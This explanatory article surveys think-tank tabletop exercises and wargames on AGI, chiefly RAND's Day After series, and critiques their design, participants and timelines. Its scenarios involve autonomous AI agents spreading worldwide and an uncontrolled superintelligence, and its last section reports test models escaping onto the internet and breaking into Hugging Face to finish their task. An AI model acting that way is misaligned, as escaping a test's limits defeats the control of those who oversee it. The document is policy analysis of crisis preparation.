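# Tabletop exercises and wargames on the arrival of AGI, run by think tanks for officials

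## What these exercises are and who runs them

Since about 2023, think tanks have put current and former government officials through simulated crises in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, has arrived or is close. About a dozen people play a national leader's senior advisers, hear a briefing on a fictional emergency, and argue about what the leader should do. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the largest series, called "Day After AGI". Other hosts include the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the makers of the game Intelligence Rising.

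*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency, which groups played in 2025. The scenario began with 26 people dead in Los Angeles after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked the players whom to blame and what to do, but nobody could tell them who was behind the attack. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried it out, had since spread through computer systems worldwide, and were starting to take control of factories, and they had to advise the president again.

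The players acted as the Principals Committee, a real cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council in which the secretaries of state, defense and other departments agree on what to recommend to the president. Most of RAND's AGI exercises simulate this committee.

### AGI, and the words for the formats

The hosts of these exercises do not share a definition of AGI. Smith and colleagues mention two: AI that performs every intellectual task a human can, at human level or better, and AI that can rapidly reach superhuman ability. Their RAND colleagues Mitre and Predd use a less demanding definition in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*: "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". In *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's account of a workshop in Ottawa, Cass-Beggs and da Mota require human proficiency in most or all relevant cognitive abilities, and reserve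 the term "artificial superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people.

An AI could pass the "wide variety" test well before it passes the "every task" test, so two players who hear that China is a year from AGI may picture different things. Players had this problem in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which centers on Chinese and American claims to be near AGI or past it. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how each player defined AGI.

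"Exercise" covers all the formats. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through a scripted crisis with a facilitator, as they did in Robot Insurgency. A wargame has opposing sides whose moves change each other's situation, and rules or an umpire to settle what happens. *Red Kraken* describes one that CSIS ran for members of Congress in July 2026. The American and Chinese sides each spread a limited stock of tokens over ten targets, including ports, freight rail and logistics software, and a side won a target when it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In a scenario workshop, participants discuss possible futures instead of managing a crisis. The participants in Ottawa compared five possible states of AI in 2030, from a stall near the present level to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

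Hosts use these labels loosely. RAND has called the same series both "exercises" and "games", and CSIS called the same event both a "tabletop exercise" and a "wargame". A more useful distinction is whether an opponent can respond to the players' decisions. In Robot Insurgency, nobody plays China or the AI agents, because the organisers wrote both halves of the story in advance. The players get the same news in the second half whatever they recommend in the first.

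### From nuclear crises to AGI

RAND settled on this one-sided design in the early 1990s, in a study for the US Air Force. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to know how the people who support defence policy in Washington would think about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. They rejected a literature review because it would have covered only the few who publish, interviews because they would have taken too long, and a questionnaire because percentages from a hand-picked sample would have looked more exact than they were. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one group as the United States and another as a new nuclear power. Each game might have developed differently, which would have made the groups' strategies hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

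Instead they sat 6 to 12 people down as advisers to the president, in a meeting like the one officials hold just before the National Security Council convenes, and moved them through three dates. On "the day of", something critical changed in the nuclear balance. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The group then went back months or years to "the day before" and asked which policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. Each step ended in a decision memo to the president. The four scenarios dealt with a loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict between two states in South Asia. A total of 239 people took part at least once, including Pentagon staff, intelligence officers, congressional staff, journalists and think-tank analysts. Millot and colleagues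 claimed no statistical weight for the results, but they believed they had found the schools of thought that would dominate the Washington debate in the near future.

*Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND reused the method for an information-warfare crisis and brought in people from the telecommunications and information industries. David Mussington set out the method in chapter 12 of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* (RAND, 2003), a chapter that Smith and colleagues cite as an inspiration for the AGI series. The AGI version keeps the advisers and the jump in time but takes two hours and has two turns (rounds of play that each open with a briefing on new events). Only some sessions go back to ask what anyone could have done earlier, which was a full step in 1993 and the one that dealt with prevention.

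These exercises also descend from wargames run for Congress. In April 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 for the House of Representatives' select committee on China. The lawmakers were to act as National Security Council advisers, according to *House China Committee Goes to War (Game)* by Ward, Berg and colleagues (2023). Two CNAS analysts, Becca Wasser and Andrew Metrick, were to play China, according to Chalfant's *House China committee will war game an invasion of Taiwan* (2023). An Associated Press reporter who watched the game described maps and markers in the style of a board game, in a report carried by The Independent. CSIS ran a simulation on the defence industry for the same committee in November 2024.

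The next game in that line, in July 2026, was about AI-enabled cyberattacks on American transport during a Taiwan crisis. CSIS used an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations to play Beijing. Unlike a scripted second turn, the agent could shift its attacks as the lawmakers moved their defences, and it did.

The US government had earlier run its own version in secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, started a scenario-planning process on AGI across several departments in 2022, he told TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". The details remain classified, so outsiders can't compare those sessions with the think tanks'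 work.

### Why RAND games AGI

Planners know roughly what a war over Taiwan would involve but far less about what an AGI crisis would look like, and RAND takes that as a reason to run games. Smith and colleagues build on *Riding the Coming Wave* (2025), a working paper by their co-author Joel Predd. AGI could affect a great deal, from economic growth to military power, but nobody can say what form the effects will take. Smith and colleagues conclude that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through rules made in advance, and that its policy will more probably take shape in response to crises and incidents. If so, the useful work now is contingency planning, which means finding out which facts, tools and response plans officials would want to use, so that these can be prepared. Smith and colleagues add that games suit problems whose structure researchers do not yet understand,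 since the players' arguments show which factors matter.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support the claim with recent history. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. They say policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. Mitre and Predd add that wrongly dismissing AGI would do more harm than preparing for it unnecessarily. They accept that forecasts are uncertain, but think a government that assumes AGI will not arrive risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

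The three historical cases show that shocks set the agenda of national security leaders. They are much weaker evidence on whether early rules would fail, because in none of them had a government tried to regulate the technology before the shock. The format also favors RAND's conclusion, since people who spend two hours in a simulated emergency will tend to ask for emergency plans. The Ottawa workshop simulated no emergency, and one of the recommendations its participants raised was that no one anywhere should develop AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Different participants and a different background paper could also explain that contrast, but it is a reason not to treat a demand for crisis plans as a rejection of early rules.

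### The size of the RAND programme, and the other exercises

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, funding it with its own income and philanthropic gifts. The first after-action report, in which the organisers summarise what players said and chose, came out in October 2025. At that time, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions over the previous year, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player-hours. With two-hour sessions, that averages 13 or 14 players per session.

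By August 2026, RAND was claiming in *"Day After" AGI Games* "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. That is hard to reconcile with Girven's count, which implies about one session a week and roughly a hundred in total by August. Either RAND sped up a great deal or it widened what it counts. The published after-action reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and a third scenario, Viral Uplift, cover only 20 runs between them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers half of those, all of Viral Uplift, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic.

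RAND Europe has also developed exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held its exercise alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that some participants played China and others played American agencies such as the CIA. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and later adopted firmer rules. TIME's reporter watched a session in Paris in which an American and a Chinese team raced each other to AGI.

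| Host | Date | Players | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office | 26 March 2025 | About 30, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | Full-day scenario workshop |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 8 April 2025 | Participants at a Johns Hopkins symposium; number not published | Tabletop exercise with American and foreign roles |
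| RAND (Robot Insurgency) | Four runs over two months from spring 2025 | 50: 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts | Day After tabletop exercise |
| RAND (Two Moonshots) | Six runs; report of October 2025 | 10 to 16 a run, by the design of the series | Day After tabletop exercise |
| Intelligence Rising, Paris | Press account of 2025 | 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers | Wargame with rival teams and a moderator |
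| RAND (Viral Uplift) | Ten runs; report of April 2026 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts | Day After tabletop exercise |
| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Three sessions; report of July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials a session | Day After tabletop exercise with cabinet roles |
| CSIS | 21 July 2026 | Members of two House committees | Wargame against an AI agent |

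The CSIS game is a borderline case because it assumed that China had capable AI but not AGI. Its announcement described China obtaining AI on the level of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, designed an exercise for the US Army that is less closely related, since its players came from industry and AGI was not the topic. The Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 to discuss AI agents for cyber defence, as it reported in *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

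CNAS, which ran the 2023 Taiwan game, has approached AGI through written analysis. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that US policymakers hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

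## How an exercise runs, from the invitation to the report

RAND designed its AGI exercises to be easy to repeat. The sessions last two hours and need no preparation from the players, so the same scenario can be run with many groups. In their report on Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues explain that AGI could affect government in so many ways that they hoped to hear from people with very different experience.

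### Who gets an invitation

For Robot Insurgency, RAND's team first listed officials whose current or most recent office worked substantially on AI policy. It then added agencies with security responsibilities that AGI might change, people whom invitees recommended, policymakers who had worked on AI in another job, and people suggested by RAND's own AI policy experts. The current officials came from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. RAND chose analysts from its own staff, universities and other think tanks for their familiarity with AI and its effects on national security. The format takes 10 to 16 players, so the team picked dates when it was confident of getting ten people with different backgrounds.

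Most of these routes reach people who already think AI is important. Smith and colleagues mixed technical specialists with non-specialists, but describe the non-specialists as policymakers with an interest in AI. An official who regards AGI as a distraction was less likely to take part, though such an official might well sit on the real committee.

Smith and colleagues also do not name the Department of Homeland Security among the departments they invited. That department coordinates the protection of infrastructure, and Robot Insurgency is about attacks on water, power and vehicles inside the United States. The players said they had no strong grasp of which infrastructure needed defending or how to defend it, and they fell back on the department's list of critical sectors. Smith and colleagues count this among seven key issues that the exercises brought out, but the players may have struggled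 partly because nobody at the table worked on infrastructure.

### Who took the seats

The table breaks down the 50 players of Robot Insurgency by session and by Smith and colleagues' categories, with totals added. "Principals" are senior decision-makers, such as department heads, and "staff" are the officials who work under them.

| Session | Current or former principals | Current or former staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
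|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Seventeen of the players, about a third, were officials, and eleven of them were in session 4, which had no analysts. The other three sessions had six officials among 39 players. In session 3, nine of the twelve people advising the president were junior analysts, and only one player had worked in government. That session can hardly be called an exercise for officials, though it may have been a useful rehearsal.

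Smith and colleagues also group current officials with former ones, so their figures don't show how many of the 17 could still act on what they heard. They put RAND's analysts in the same category as outsiders, so a reader of the Robot Insurgency report can't tell how many of the 33 analysts worked for RAND, which ran the exercise. RAND was more open about this in 1993, when Millot and colleagues listed RAND's own people separately (39 of 239 participants), printed the participants' names in an appendix, and left readers to decide whether the mix was balanced.

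Girven's count for the whole series implies an average of 13 or 14 players, which is comfortably within the format's limits. The Robot Insurgency sessions were slightly smaller, averaging 12.5 players, and the Viral Uplift sessions that Shenk and colleagues describe averaged about 12.

However, Girven does not say how many different people RAND reached. Girven's 1,400 player-hours amount to about 700 seats, and some people may have filled more than one. In the 1993 study, 239 people filled 345 seats across the four scenarios.

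### Two hours in the room

The facilitator opens the meeting as National Security Advisor. RAND asks the players only for light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury secretary should look after the Treasury's interests and responsibilities, but need not stick to them or imitate any past or present secretary, so an analyst who has never worked at the Treasury can play the part. Light role-play probably also makes the meeting more harmonious than a real one, where each department has a budget and a reputation to protect. Some groups have no committee roles and speak from their own experience.

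Peter deLeon described this trade-off in a 1973 RAND paper on scenario design. He thought games could not capture the full richness of bureaucratic politics but could isolate a decision from bureaucratic noise. A wargaming blog summarises the paper, and its post *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) discusses RAND's format.

Turn 1 begins with a briefing. A subject-matter expert presents the fictional intelligence reports and what the public knows, and the players ask questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the options and the likely consequences of each. The organisers give the players "courses of action" to start from, which the story presents as the work of the players' staffs.

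These prepared options can influence what players decide. In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, nobody has told the players who carried out the cyberattack. But in the summary by Smith and colleagues, the government in the story is already weighing military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". If the players saw this, they had the idea of a shutdown and a strong hint about the culprit before anyone spoke. DeLeon warned that a menu of options can make some choices look better than others without the designer intending it, and can leave players less able and less inclined to invent their own. The argument for a menu is that a dozen people with two hours would otherwise spend much of that time working out what a government can do.

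Turn 2 moves the story forward, and the situation usually gets worse or changes in a way nobody expected. The expert gives another briefing and the players discuss their options again. In Robot Insurgency, this turn reveals who carried out the attack. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues kept the Chinese programme from turn 1 and added an American company's claim to have reached AGI. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues gave officials a crisis over a government-backed AI model in turn 1, then introduced a rival model whose parameters anyone could download, so the officials lost the leverage they had just been using. At the end of the turn, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first advice.

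Some sessions then return participants to a time before the crisis, a step RAND now calls "backcasting". According to the 2009 blog post, this step sets a Day After game apart from other crisis exercises. The post compares it with the "pre-mortem", a technique of the psychologist Gary Klein in which people who have drafted a plan imagine that it has failed a year later and write down why. Both techniques make it easier to raise doubts, because participants start from the disaster and don't have to predict it.

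In at least two of the Robot Insurgency sessions that included backcasting, players discussed building shutdown switches into networked products ahead of time. They also raised the risks to security and civil rights, and the difficulty of getting so many manufacturers to cooperate. People are more likely to consider these drawbacks when they imagine installing a switch in peacetime than when they want one in an emergency, which is a good reason to keep the backcasting step. RAND made it optional, and lack of time is one likely reason. Even if the briefings took no time, two hours shared among 12 players would give each of them ten minutes to speak.

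### From notes to findings

A notetaker records the discussion under the headings the final report will use. *Key issues* are judgments on which the players' advice depends, such as who carried out the attack. *Capabilities* are things the players wish the government had. *Playbooks* are response plans that someone would need to write before the crisis. The notetaker records both the needs that players state and those that their discussion implies. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes from every run and decide what belongs under each heading.

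In all four sessions, players doubted that the United States could switch off robots, vehicles and other software-controlled machines on a large scale, and they asked whether it could switch off only the riskiest. The analysts recorded the options for shutting down particular systems as a key issue. They inferred that the government would need to know which systems are in use and how to work with the companies that own them. They then listed targeted shutdown as a capability and added a playbook for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents. These three entries came from one strand of conversation, and many others in the report overlap in the same way. The full report has seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, all from eight hours of discussion.

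The lists also mix common concerns with rare ones. The numbered capabilities include a way to shut down specific systems, which players in every session wanted, and communications the attackers had not compromised, which players in only one session said they would need. Smith and colleagues usually say how many sessions raised a point, but they describe how many players did with words such as "many" and "some". A phrase like "in all exercises" therefore gives session 3, with one official, the same weight as session 4, with eleven.

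It is also unclear how the analysts chose their top priorities. At the front of their report, Smith and colleagues name three: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Targeted shutdown comes first in the full list of capabilities, but at the front it appears only as part of the response plan. Smith and colleagues describe no vote or ranking by the players, so the analysts probably chose the three themselves.

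In 1993, groups wrote memos to the president, which gave RAND documents from the players themselves. Smith and colleagues mention no such memos. Their evidence is the notes, and they don't describe having two analysts sort the same notes separately and compare results. Colleagues reviewed the report before publication, but a reviewer working from the finished text can't easily see what the notetakers missed. The findings may still be right. Most are modest and sensible, and a careful observer could well have reached them. But a line that begins "participants identified" may describe something a player said or something an analyst concluded the player would need.

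RAND has kept the same three headings as the series has grown. Shenk and colleagues used them for Viral Uplift, and Sytsma (2026) used them in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* for 26 games about AI-driven economic disruption, more than the three earlier reports cover together. The shared headings make it easier to compare scenarios, which Smith and colleagues want to do to find recurring needs. They also leave no obvious place in the record for anything that doesn't fit, such as a player's view that the scenario is implausible.

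### No opponent and no umpire

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a game needs at least two sides that make their own decisions, neither knowing what the other is planning. Only then, he said in a passage quoted on the same wargaming blog, do players bargain, threaten, misread each other and have to guess what the other side has already done. He thought a single team could not produce any of this, however clever its members. By that standard, RAND's AGI sessions are not games. In Two Moonshots, the players argue about whether to race China or seek an understanding with it, but there is no Chinese team to refuse the offer or mistake it for a trick.

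RAND's players also never find out whether their advice would have worked. One group might recommend cutting suspect data centres off from the network at once, and another might recommend preparing for war with China. Every group then hears that AI agents have spread around the world, so the news is not evidence that isolating the data centres failed. The players can look back and judge their own advice, but nobody else does. When they asked whether a selective shutdown was even possible, there was no umpire to answer, so the question went into the report as one for the government to investigate.

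Adding an umpire would take much more work. In a 1985 RAND paper that the blog also summarises, William Jones described games in which each team handed in written instructions at the end of a move. A control team then worked out the results, decided how far to advance the clock, and wrote a new scenario for the next move. That is hard to fit into two hours, and in a game about AGI the control team would often be guessing. Nobody knows, for example, how well a shutdown would work against kinds of AI agents that do not yet exist, and an umpire's ruling might give a guess more authority than it deserved.

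RAND adopted the fixed script in 1993 partly so that it could compare groups, but Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion. RAND had done much the same in 1995, when it ran its information-warfare exercise six times in five months and revised it as it went. Such revisions improve the material, but when session 4 differs from session 1, part of the difference may come from the script.

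DeLeon distinguished games that open in a crisis, where players have to act, from games that start earlier and let the players' own moves bring the crisis on. He thought the first kind suited less knowledgeable players, such as university students, while professionals could often drive the action themselves. RAND uses the first kind with some very senior people. The choice is defensible, since hardly anyone has professional experience of an AGI crisis. RAND made a similar case in 1996, when it said the Day After method helped policymakers learn about a new and technical subject quickly. But opening in a crisis leaves the decisions that come before it, which are the ones officials can still make today, to the backcasting.

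Smith and colleagues plan to make later runs more demanding. Some players may get the ability to analyse the attack and trace its source quickly, which the first groups had asked for. Others may face a version in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. Players may also receive finished playbooks to criticise. These changes would show whether players who have a tool give different advice from players who only wished for it. Smith and colleagues also hope to judge which policies would be best by running a single scenario enough times. To do that, they would need a way to estimate each policy's effects, which a fixed second briefing can't provide.

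## How soon advanced AI arrives in the scenarios

RAND and CSIS set their crises on a single date about a year ahead, while the Ottawa workshop looked about five years ahead and compared several speeds of AI progress. The time frame limits what players can usefully recommend. A government with a year to prepare can write an emergency plan, but it can't replace the control systems in all its water plants.

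### A crisis about a year away

RAND sets its AGI exercises 12 to 18 months after the day of play. Smith and colleagues say they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like in the short term because AI is improving so quickly. They tell players to assume that technology and world politics will have changed little by then. Computer networks still have today's vulnerabilities, American politics has the same tone, and anything the briefing leaves out is as it is now.

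RAND has not always kept to its own interval between the date of play and the date of the scenario. Groups began playing Robot Insurgency in spring 2025, and its first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year later. CSIS held a wargame on 21 July 2026 with a scenario that opens in the summer of 2027. That game did not assume AGI, so it required a smaller advance in technology.

Keeping the rest of the world as it is has practical benefits. If the briefing also described a new economy and new alliances, players would spend their two hours learning about them. In a familiar world, they can use what they know about their departments, and officials could immediately start fixing any weaknesses the players find.

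But it is odd to imagine AI advancing greatly while nothing else changes. Weaker versions of Robot Insurgency's AI agents would probably have been around for months before the attack. Companies would have been using them, security teams would have used them to look for flaws in their own networks, and the president's advisers would already have dealt with smaller incidents. The government might also have had AI to help trace an attack.

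How plausible RAND's setting is depends on a dispute about AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, March 2026), RAND's own review of AGI forecasting, describes it as a disagreement over "takeoff", the speed at which AI improves after it reaches human level. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each version in use before the next one arrives. If he is right, a country on the edge of AGI will already look very different from today's, and RAND's setting is implausible. Other researchers think AI could automate AI research inside one company and make years of progress in months or weeks, before outsiders notice. A startlingly capable AI could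 then appear in a world much like today's.

Slow adoption could have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories began adopting it. AGI could exist for some time before most of the economy looked any different, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

RAND's instruction therefore suits only some views of AI progress. Smith and colleagues don't argue for any of these views, and may simply have wanted a short briefing. The instruction gives players practice at being surprised, but much less at spotting a crisis while it is still building, which they would need if Christiano is right.

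### Five speeds in Ottawa

CIGI made the speed of AI progress one of the topics of its workshop on 26 March 2025. Before the workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota sent participants a background paper describing five trajectories that AI might follow to 2030, and the groups spent the day on its scenarios.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Scenarios that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today | AI Stall |
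| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but stuck on abilities that AGI would need | None of its own; treated as similar to "fast" |
| Fast | Much more capable, still short of AGI | Precarious Precipice |
| Accelerating | AGI, probably because AI has sped up AI research | None |
| Exponential | Superintelligence, far beyond people in most or all cognitive abilities | Hypercompetition, Hyperpower, Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) |

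Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined the five speeds with two other unknowns, whether people can reliably control the AI and whether there are many leading developers, two or only one. They chose five of the 30 possible combinations, leaning towards extreme ones because they considered these harder for governments and thought they got less attention.

They left out the trajectory that ends in AGI because they think AGI would be a brief stage. In their view, whoever built the first human-level AI could run many copies at high speed and would reach superintelligence almost at once. They think people are highly unlikely to control a superintelligence on short timelines, but they kept two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

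As a result, three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030. Participants discussed Hypercompetition and Hyperpower in two versions each, so five of the day's seven scenario discussions were about superintelligence and none was about a world with AGI but nothing stronger. Many experts would dispute that choice. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that thinks a decade or more might separate AI able to fully automate research from superintelligence, because hardware, data or new ideas could run short. During that time governments would be living with AGI, the situation RAND's exercises are meant to prepare them for.

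The discussions went as follows.

- **AI Stall.** Participants thought that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even if the models stopped improving. They worried that whole sectors would come to depend on the same few systems, and that security services would adopt new tools too slowly. They recommended sharing more information with companies and studying the effects on jobs.
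- **Precarious Precipice.** AI is close to human level in many fields, and AGI always seems one discovery away. Participants feared that people would forget how to do work they had handed to machines, and that AI agents might collude in attacks. Their suggestions included licences for AI developers and an incident-reporting system like the one in aviation.
- **Hypercompetition.** Several actors each control a superintelligence. Where these were companies, participants expected governments to try to nationalise them. Where they were the American and Chinese states, participants expected something like the Cold War, with a danger that one side would misjudge the other's lead and strike first. They thought export controls necessary but easy to get wrong.
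- **Hyperpower.** One actor controls the only superintelligence. Where that was the United States, participants saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk, since a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. They added that a false belief that somebody had superintelligence could be enough to start a conflict. Where it was China, they found no benefits at all, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".
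- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody controls the superintelligence. Participants expected events to move faster than governments could decide. They considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses and accepted that this would cause mass starvation. Their strongest recommendation was to prevent the situation through international agreements.

The workshop's location probably explains part of the contrast between the two Hyperpower discussions. Several participants reasoned that the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on good terms with the United States.

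In the closing session, one participant said the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. Others asked for early warning, with agreed measures of AI capability and a planned response for each threshold. Both points came from comparing scenarios and would be harder to reach in an exercise with a single scripted crisis.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 2026 report calls on governments to prepare for every trajectory, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even AI short of AGI creates security risks that may need international coordination, and that governments should build the means to coordinate in advance. They also warn that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one to two years away, which would mean 2027 or 2028. This warning is their own judgment, and they report no poll of what the participants expected.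 They cite AI companies that claim to be on course for AGI by 2027, but advise caution because companies have reasons to exaggerate.

The report then sorts possible policies into "no regrets" measures, useful in most or all futures, and "necessary bets" for particular scenarios. The first group includes protecting digital systems from attack and limiting access to the tools for making biological material. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both groups as soon as possible, since acting now would cost little compared with the worst outcomes, but they don't estimate the costs. Some of the bets also conflict. The list for AI Stall includes removing regulations that slow AI adoption, while the list for Precarious Precipice includes international limits on it. A government can plan for both but would struggle to do both at once, which seems a good reason to keep the bets separate from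 the "no regrets" measures.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, built on the same principle, offers European policymakers five futures, from a new "AI winter" (a long slump in progress) to an explosion in machine intelligence. RAND's format never raises the possibility that progress stops, because Smith and colleagues describe each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future that AI has transformed.

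### The assumptions beside the forecasts

| Exercise | When people played it | Date in the scenario | AI that the organisers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Day After series | Repeatedly | 12 to 18 months ahead | Varies by scenario |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agents that nobody controls, spreading worldwide |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office | March 2025 | 2030 | Five levels, from a stall to superintelligence |
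| CSIS | July 2026 | Summer 2027 | Agents skilled at cyberattacks, without AGI |

Published forecasts of AGI cover a far wider range of dates than the scenarios do. Sarma and colleagues collect the main forecasts as of early 2026. RAND and the Centre for Future Generations give a range of 2030 to 2040 in a joint 2025 paper on whether Europe is ready for AGI.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Central date or range |
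|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, taken in 2023 | "High-level machine intelligence" | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own less demanding test | About 2033 |
| Models based on growth in computing power, with updated data | Human-level or transformative AI | About 2030 |
| RAND and the Centre for Future Generations | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier |
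| Leaders of major AI companies and some other forecasters | AGI, variously defined | One to four years from early 2026 |

RAND's figure of 12 to 18 months matches only the last row of the table. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues caution that the companies with the boldest timelines often spend the most on AI, so their spending only weakly supports their forecasts.

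The Ottawa assumptions are early too. Superintelligence by 2030 would arrive no later than the central dates most of these forecasts give for AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that they could have picked 2027 or 2035 instead, and that moving the date would only change how likely each level of AI is.

None of the forecasts is a firm standard for judging a scenario. The 2047 figure comes from a survey that was more than two years old when Sarma and colleagues reported it. The equivalent survey a year earlier had given 2060, so a new one might well produce an earlier date again. The wording of the question matters even more, since the researchers' median answer differed by 69 years when they were asked about the automation of all labour instead of high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in two ways, as machines that outperform people at every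 task and as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

They also present the 2030 to 2040 range as an independent European assessment that agrees with the other methods. But RAND co-published that assessment, and by their own account it reviews the same evidence, so the agreement adds little support.

Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about 2070 when asked in 2020, and in about 2033 by early 2026. But their date moved later in early 2025. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) reported that April that it had slipped from March 2030 to November 2032 since February. At about the same time, RAND's groups were advising on a crisis set for the coming winter. Sarma and colleagues rate the long-run shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one, because nobody has a track record of predicting an event that happens once.

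These forecasts are also about AGI, but some AI crises could happen without it. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology before it meets any definition of AGI. An AI that can spread through computer networks, for example, might still be poor at most human work. Comparing Robot Insurgency's date with the AGI forecasts may therefore make the scenario look more premature than it was.

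### When Robot Insurgency's date arrived

RAND published the report by Smith and colleagues on 22 October 2025, just as the period chosen for its fictional attack was beginning. No such attack happened that winter.

AI did advance quickly over those months. Sarma and colleagues record that four leading developers released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. In December the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as the first to be instrumental in creating itself.

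One episode that winter briefly looked like a mild version of the scenario. In late January, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as users, drew wide attention. Security researchers then found that its databases were exposed and that people had directed much of the activity. An observer who had blamed independent AI agents would have been largely wrong. Robot Insurgency's players were trying to avoid the opposite mistake, blaming people for what AI agents had done.

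A closer match came in July 2026, after the scenario's date had passed. According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for hacking ability had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, to complete their test. The models acted outside the limits of the test but were still working towards its goal, their target was an online platform rather than machines in the physical world, and OpenAI reported what had happened. In RAND's story, by contrast, the agents have no known motive and nobody can say at first who is responsible.

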